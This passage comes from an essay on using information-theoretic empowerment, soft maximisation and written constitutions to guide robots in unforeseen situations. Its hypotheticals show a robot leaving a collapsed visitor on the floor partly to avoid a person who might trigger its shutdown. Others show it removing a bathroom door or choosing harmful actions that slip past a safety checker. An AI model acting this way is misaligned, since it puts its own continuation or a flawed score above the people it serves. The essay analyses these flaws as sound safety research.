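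### Changed bodies and surroundings

The premise about bodies and surroundings is mathematically sound. Salge and Polani want a principle that engineers don't have to rewrite whenever they change a robot's body. They cite simulations in which an agent that could move and place blocks rebuilt its surroundings to raise its empowerment. The structures it built reflected what its body could do.

Some experiments described earlier also changed the conditions. When Salge and Polani gave the robot with the safety shutdown a better model of the person, its preferred positions shifted to match. Jung, Polani and Stone's controller learned how a pendulum behaves while trying to control it. In another pendulum simulation, a stronger motor was enough to make the controller leave the pole hanging.

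These experiments show that one formula can produce different, often sensible behaviour as conditions change, but the hanging pendulum did not behave as the designer wanted. The researchers had also built the simulated worlds themselves, so they could choose sensors and a horizon that suited those worlds.

Empowerment scores do not always rank the robot's options. In the laser simulation, the score was the same wherever the robot was too far away to affect the person, so it gave the robot no basis for choosing between those positions. Where scores differ, following them helps only if a higher score means a better outcome. That depends on the forward model, the sensors and the horizon, and the designer has to settle much of this before the unforeseen situation arises.

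### Predictions without experience

A forward model is usually least reliable in an unfamiliar situation. If the robot considers several models $m$ possible, it predicts the next reading by averaging over them:

$$p(s \mid a) = \sum_m p(m)\,p(s \mid a, m)$$

The empowerment formula uses only this average, so spread in the predictions lowers empowerment whether it comes from chance events in the world or from the robot's lack of experience.

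For example, a robot might enter a lift with two unlabelled buttons, one for up and one for down. It doesn't know which is which, so it predicts an even chance of either direction for both buttons. Its empowerment is therefore zero, the same as in a faulty lift that picks a direction at random. By pressing one button, the robot would learn how the working lift behaves and gain one bit of empowerment, while in the faulty lift its empowerment would stay at zero. A robot that predicts what it will learn can calculate that the press is worthwhile, but one that assumes its forward model will stay the same assigns zero empowerment to both lifts.

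A robot that learns while it operates may therefore avoid new situations at first, just as it avoids strangers. Besides socialisation, Salge and Polani suggest adjusting the resolution of its senses or the scope of its attention as it learns.

A robot that has never driven on wet tiles should probably stay on the carpet until somebody shows it how the tiles behave. Such caution about the unknown is often useful, but it does harm when a stranger needs help.

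Suppose a visitor has collapsed in the hallway and can't move, so their empowerment is zero. If the robot knew that the visitor could walk once they were on their feet, it would predict a gain of 2.32 bits from helping them up. If it thinks there is only an even chance that they can walk, it predicts that each step will succeed half the time, and the gain falls to 1.00 bit. Approaching the visitor also lowers the robot's own empowerment. In an earlier example, a person with an even chance of triggering the robot's shutdown cut its empowerment from 2.32 bits to 1.16. If the designer weighted the robot's and the visitor's empowerment equally, the robot's loss of 1.16 bits would outweigh the visitor's gain of 1.00, and the robot would leave the visitor on the floor.

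Giving robot empowerment a much smaller weight solves this case. The change doesn't help if the robot has no idea what the visitor's actions would lead to, because its model then assigns the visitor zero bits of empowerment whether or not the robot helps.

Caution also requires the robot to detect when its predictions are unreliable. A robot that confidently mistakes a drop for more floor has no reason to slow down. The follower robot and the pendulum controller learned Gaussian process models, which typically become less certain far from their data, whereas a neural network can make wrong predictions there with high confidence.

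*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* acknowledges a similar limit on its guarantees. They apply to the robot's model of the person, and would carry over to the actual person only if someone could bound the model's error. This is hardest to do in situations nobody has seen before.

### What the model of the person leaves out

A robot protects only the kinds of influence that its model of a person's senses includes. Salge and Polani suggest that evolution tends to remove animal senses that register nothing relevant. A robot's designer has to judge which senses to include, and one that seemed irrelevant during design may matter later.

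Suppose a woman is in a bathroom with the door open. She can step in any of four directions, stand still or push the door shut. A robot could leave the door alone or take it off its hinges. The table shows her one-step empowerment, assuming that people outside can see her unless she shuts the door.

| What the robot's model of her senses includes | Door left in place | Door removed |
|---|---|---|
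| Her position | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Her position and whether others can see her | 2.58 bits | 2.32 bits |

If the model includes only the person's position, shutting the door has the same result as standing still, so removing the door doesn't reduce her empowerment. If there is any chance that the door will jam and trap her, the robot then has a reason to remove it. Once the model includes whether others can see her, the robot has a reason to leave the door in place, because the door gives her control over her privacy.

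Adding a sense doesn't work as well for pain. Suppose the model has a reading that is either "in pain" or "free of pain". A patient in constant pain can't change this reading, so it adds nothing to their empowerment. The same is true of a patient kept comfortable by a steady dose of medicine. A patient who can switch a painkiller pump on and off gets one bit of empowerment from the reading. The robot therefore has a reason to provide the pump, but if the patient can't operate one, it has no reason to prefer relief to pain unless the pain also limits what the patient can do, for example by stopping them from walking. Individual power can distinguish the patient in constant pain from the comfortable one, provided the designer puts "free of pain" on the list of goals.

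If a designer who is unsure what will matter includes every available reading, the problem of the seven useless toggles returns, because the robot would also protect people's influence over things nobody cares about.

### How far ahead to look

Salge and Polani think that a robot guided by human empowerment might stop a bullet or keep someone from falling into a pit. The robot would need a far longer time horizon to accept something that people dislike now but benefit from later. They compare this with environmental law, which limits long-term damage by restricting what people may do.

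Suppose a town has eight ways to use its river, and dumping waste would be a ninth. Dumping raises the town's score from 3.00 bits a year to 3.17, but after ten years it leaves only four uses, or 2 bits a year. A planning system that adds up the yearly scores will favour a ban only if it looks at least 12 years ahead. The planning horizon has to be longer than the delay before the damage appears, and the designer doesn't know that delay in a situation nobody foresaw.

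Choosing a very long horizon as a precaution takes a lot of computation. A robot that plans in one-second steps with five possible actions has to consider 25 sequences to predict a fall two seconds away. To predict that fumes from a heater will overcome someone in an hour, it has to consider $5^{3600}$ sequences, a number with more than 2,500 digits. Planning in 12-minute steps reduces this to 3,125, but the robot then can't represent the fall, so it would need both time scales at once.

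Looking further ahead also makes predictions less certain. Suppose the robot chooses whether to open a window, and its model includes a 10% chance at each step that something unpredictable switches the window between open and shut. The robot's choice gives it 0.53 bits of influence over the window after one step, 0.08 bits after five and 0.008 after ten. The calculation therefore soon assigns almost no value to actions whose benefits come late. This value falls faster when the robot knows less about its surroundings.

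Salge and Polani conclude that human empowerment best suits short-term interactions with immediate consequences. This claim is reasonable, but much narrower than the claim that empowerment can guide a robot in any situation its rules don't cover.

### Making better actions more likely

Every score will be wrong in some situations, and a robot that always chooses the highest-scoring action tends to choose one whose score is too high. Suppose 100 actions are equally good, but the robot's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of half a bit. On average, the highest estimate will be about 1.25 bits too high.

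Heitzig and Potham therefore use soft maximisation, in which a higher score only makes an action more likely:

$$\Pr(a_R \mid s) \propto 2^{\beta_R Q(s,a_R)}$$

Here $Q$ is the long-term human power, in bits, that the robot expects after the action $a_R$, and $\beta_R$ sets how strongly the robot favours actions with higher $Q$. If $\beta_R$ is 1, each additional bit doubles an action's probability. As $\beta_R$ grows, the robot comes closer to always choosing the action with the highest $Q$. A designer could use the same rule with empowerment scores.

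Heitzig and Potham describe the choice of $\beta_R$ as a trade-off. A low value leads to more actions that their measure rates as disempowering, and a high value to more actions that only seem empowering.

Soft maximisation works well against random errors. In the example with 100 actions, setting $\beta_R$ to 1 reduces the average overestimate from 1.25 bits to about 0.17. It helps less when the error is always in the same direction. If the woman has shut the bathroom door, the model that includes only her position calculates her empowerment as 2.00 bits with the door shut and 2.32 if the robot opens it. A strict maximiser would open the door every time, and a soft one with $\beta_R = 1$ would still open it 56% of the time.

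The method also makes a robot take some actions that it correctly rates as bad. With $\beta_R = 1$, the robot chooses an action that is five bits worse than the only alternative 3% of the time. Over a hundred such decisions, it has a 95% chance of doing so at least once. The risk grows with the number of bad options. If one good action competes with 100 that are each five bits worse, the robot picks a bad one 76% of the time. Doubling $\beta_R$ reduces this to 9%, but a robot arm carrying a kettle can drop it in far more than a hundred ways. Soft maximisation therefore needs to be combined with firm limits on what the robot may do.

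Heitzig and Potham also suggest that the robot should assume it has some chance of breaking down at each step. A handrail adds little for someone the robot can always carry upstairs. If the robot might fail, the handrail becomes valuable, so the robot has a reason to install one. This prepares people for a breakdown, which designers can anticipate, but not for other failures.

### Written rules in new cases

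A robot that follows written rules can handle a new case differently, by using a language model to apply a rule to events that the rule's author never considered. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) partly tested this in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* by applying constitutions generated from edited photographs to their questions about injuries.

One short constitution raised agreement with people by about five percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, to 94.7%, and by less than three for GPT-4 Turbo, to 93.2%. That is about eight more matching answers for Gemini and four for GPT-4 Turbo, and the models without rules were again asked a vaguer question. Another generated constitution made almost no difference. This is modest evidence that rules can carry over to new kinds of danger, and newer models have long since overtaken the two tested here.

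Language can also express purposes that a physical prediction leaves out. In an example from Sermanet and colleagues, sawing the leg off a table is desirable if a construction robot is demolishing a wooden structure, but not if a robot butler is clearing the dining table. If the table, the saw and the person's physical options are the same in both cases, human empowerment is the same too.

Rules still leave gaps, because automatic amendments cover only cases the language model can generate. Sermanet and colleagues say that no constitution can be perfect, because nobody can fully predict the future, and that a robot needs common sense to interpret its rules. In an unforeseen case, much depends on the underlying model's judgement.

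### Rules that forbid and empowerment that chooses

Since the two methods have different weaknesses, a designer could combine them. Sermanet and colleagues sketch a separate "safety brain" that would check each instruction against a constitution before it reached the robot's body, though they didn't build the whole system. Such a checker could remove forbidden actions, and the robot could use empowerment to rank the rest. A rule against intruding on someone who is washing would protect the woman in the bathroom even if the robot's model of her senses included only her position. The robot could then use empowerment to choose between two permitted routes past the bathroom.

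The example of the collapsed visitor shows that prohibitions aren't enough. If the rules only forbid harmful actions, the robot is still allowed to drive away, and doing so may give it more empowerment than staying. The constitution would also have to require the robot to call for help.

Ranking by empowerment also makes the checker's mistakes matter more. Suppose the checker catches 99% of 200 harmful actions, so two get through along with 100 safe ones. If the two harmful actions each score one bit higher than the safe ones, a strict maximiser will always choose one of the two. A soft maximiser with $\beta_R = 1$ will do so only about 4% of the time, so soft maximisation is especially useful when a checker is combined with ranking by empowerment.

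The checker could also refer doubtful cases to a person. In their video demonstration, Sermanet and colleagues had the model estimate how likely an instruction was to break the constitution. It gave 0% for cutting a banana and 92% when a hand lay on the board. A robot could act on low estimates, refuse on high ones and ask a person about the rest. However, a model can be confidently wrong about rules too.

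In the reverse combination, a measure of power determines which actions are permitted, and people's requests decide among them. Heitzig and Potham suggest using a limit on aggregate power this way for a robot that assists a user. The limit could stop the robot from carrying out a request that would leave someone permanently trapped, even if no rule mentioned the danger. But they warn that such a limit may be impossible to satisfy. In a house fire, every available action might reduce people's power, leaving the robot with no permitted action. A designer would have to add a fallback, such as choosing the action that reduces power least, but in a fire that choice would depend on the robot's least reliable predictions.
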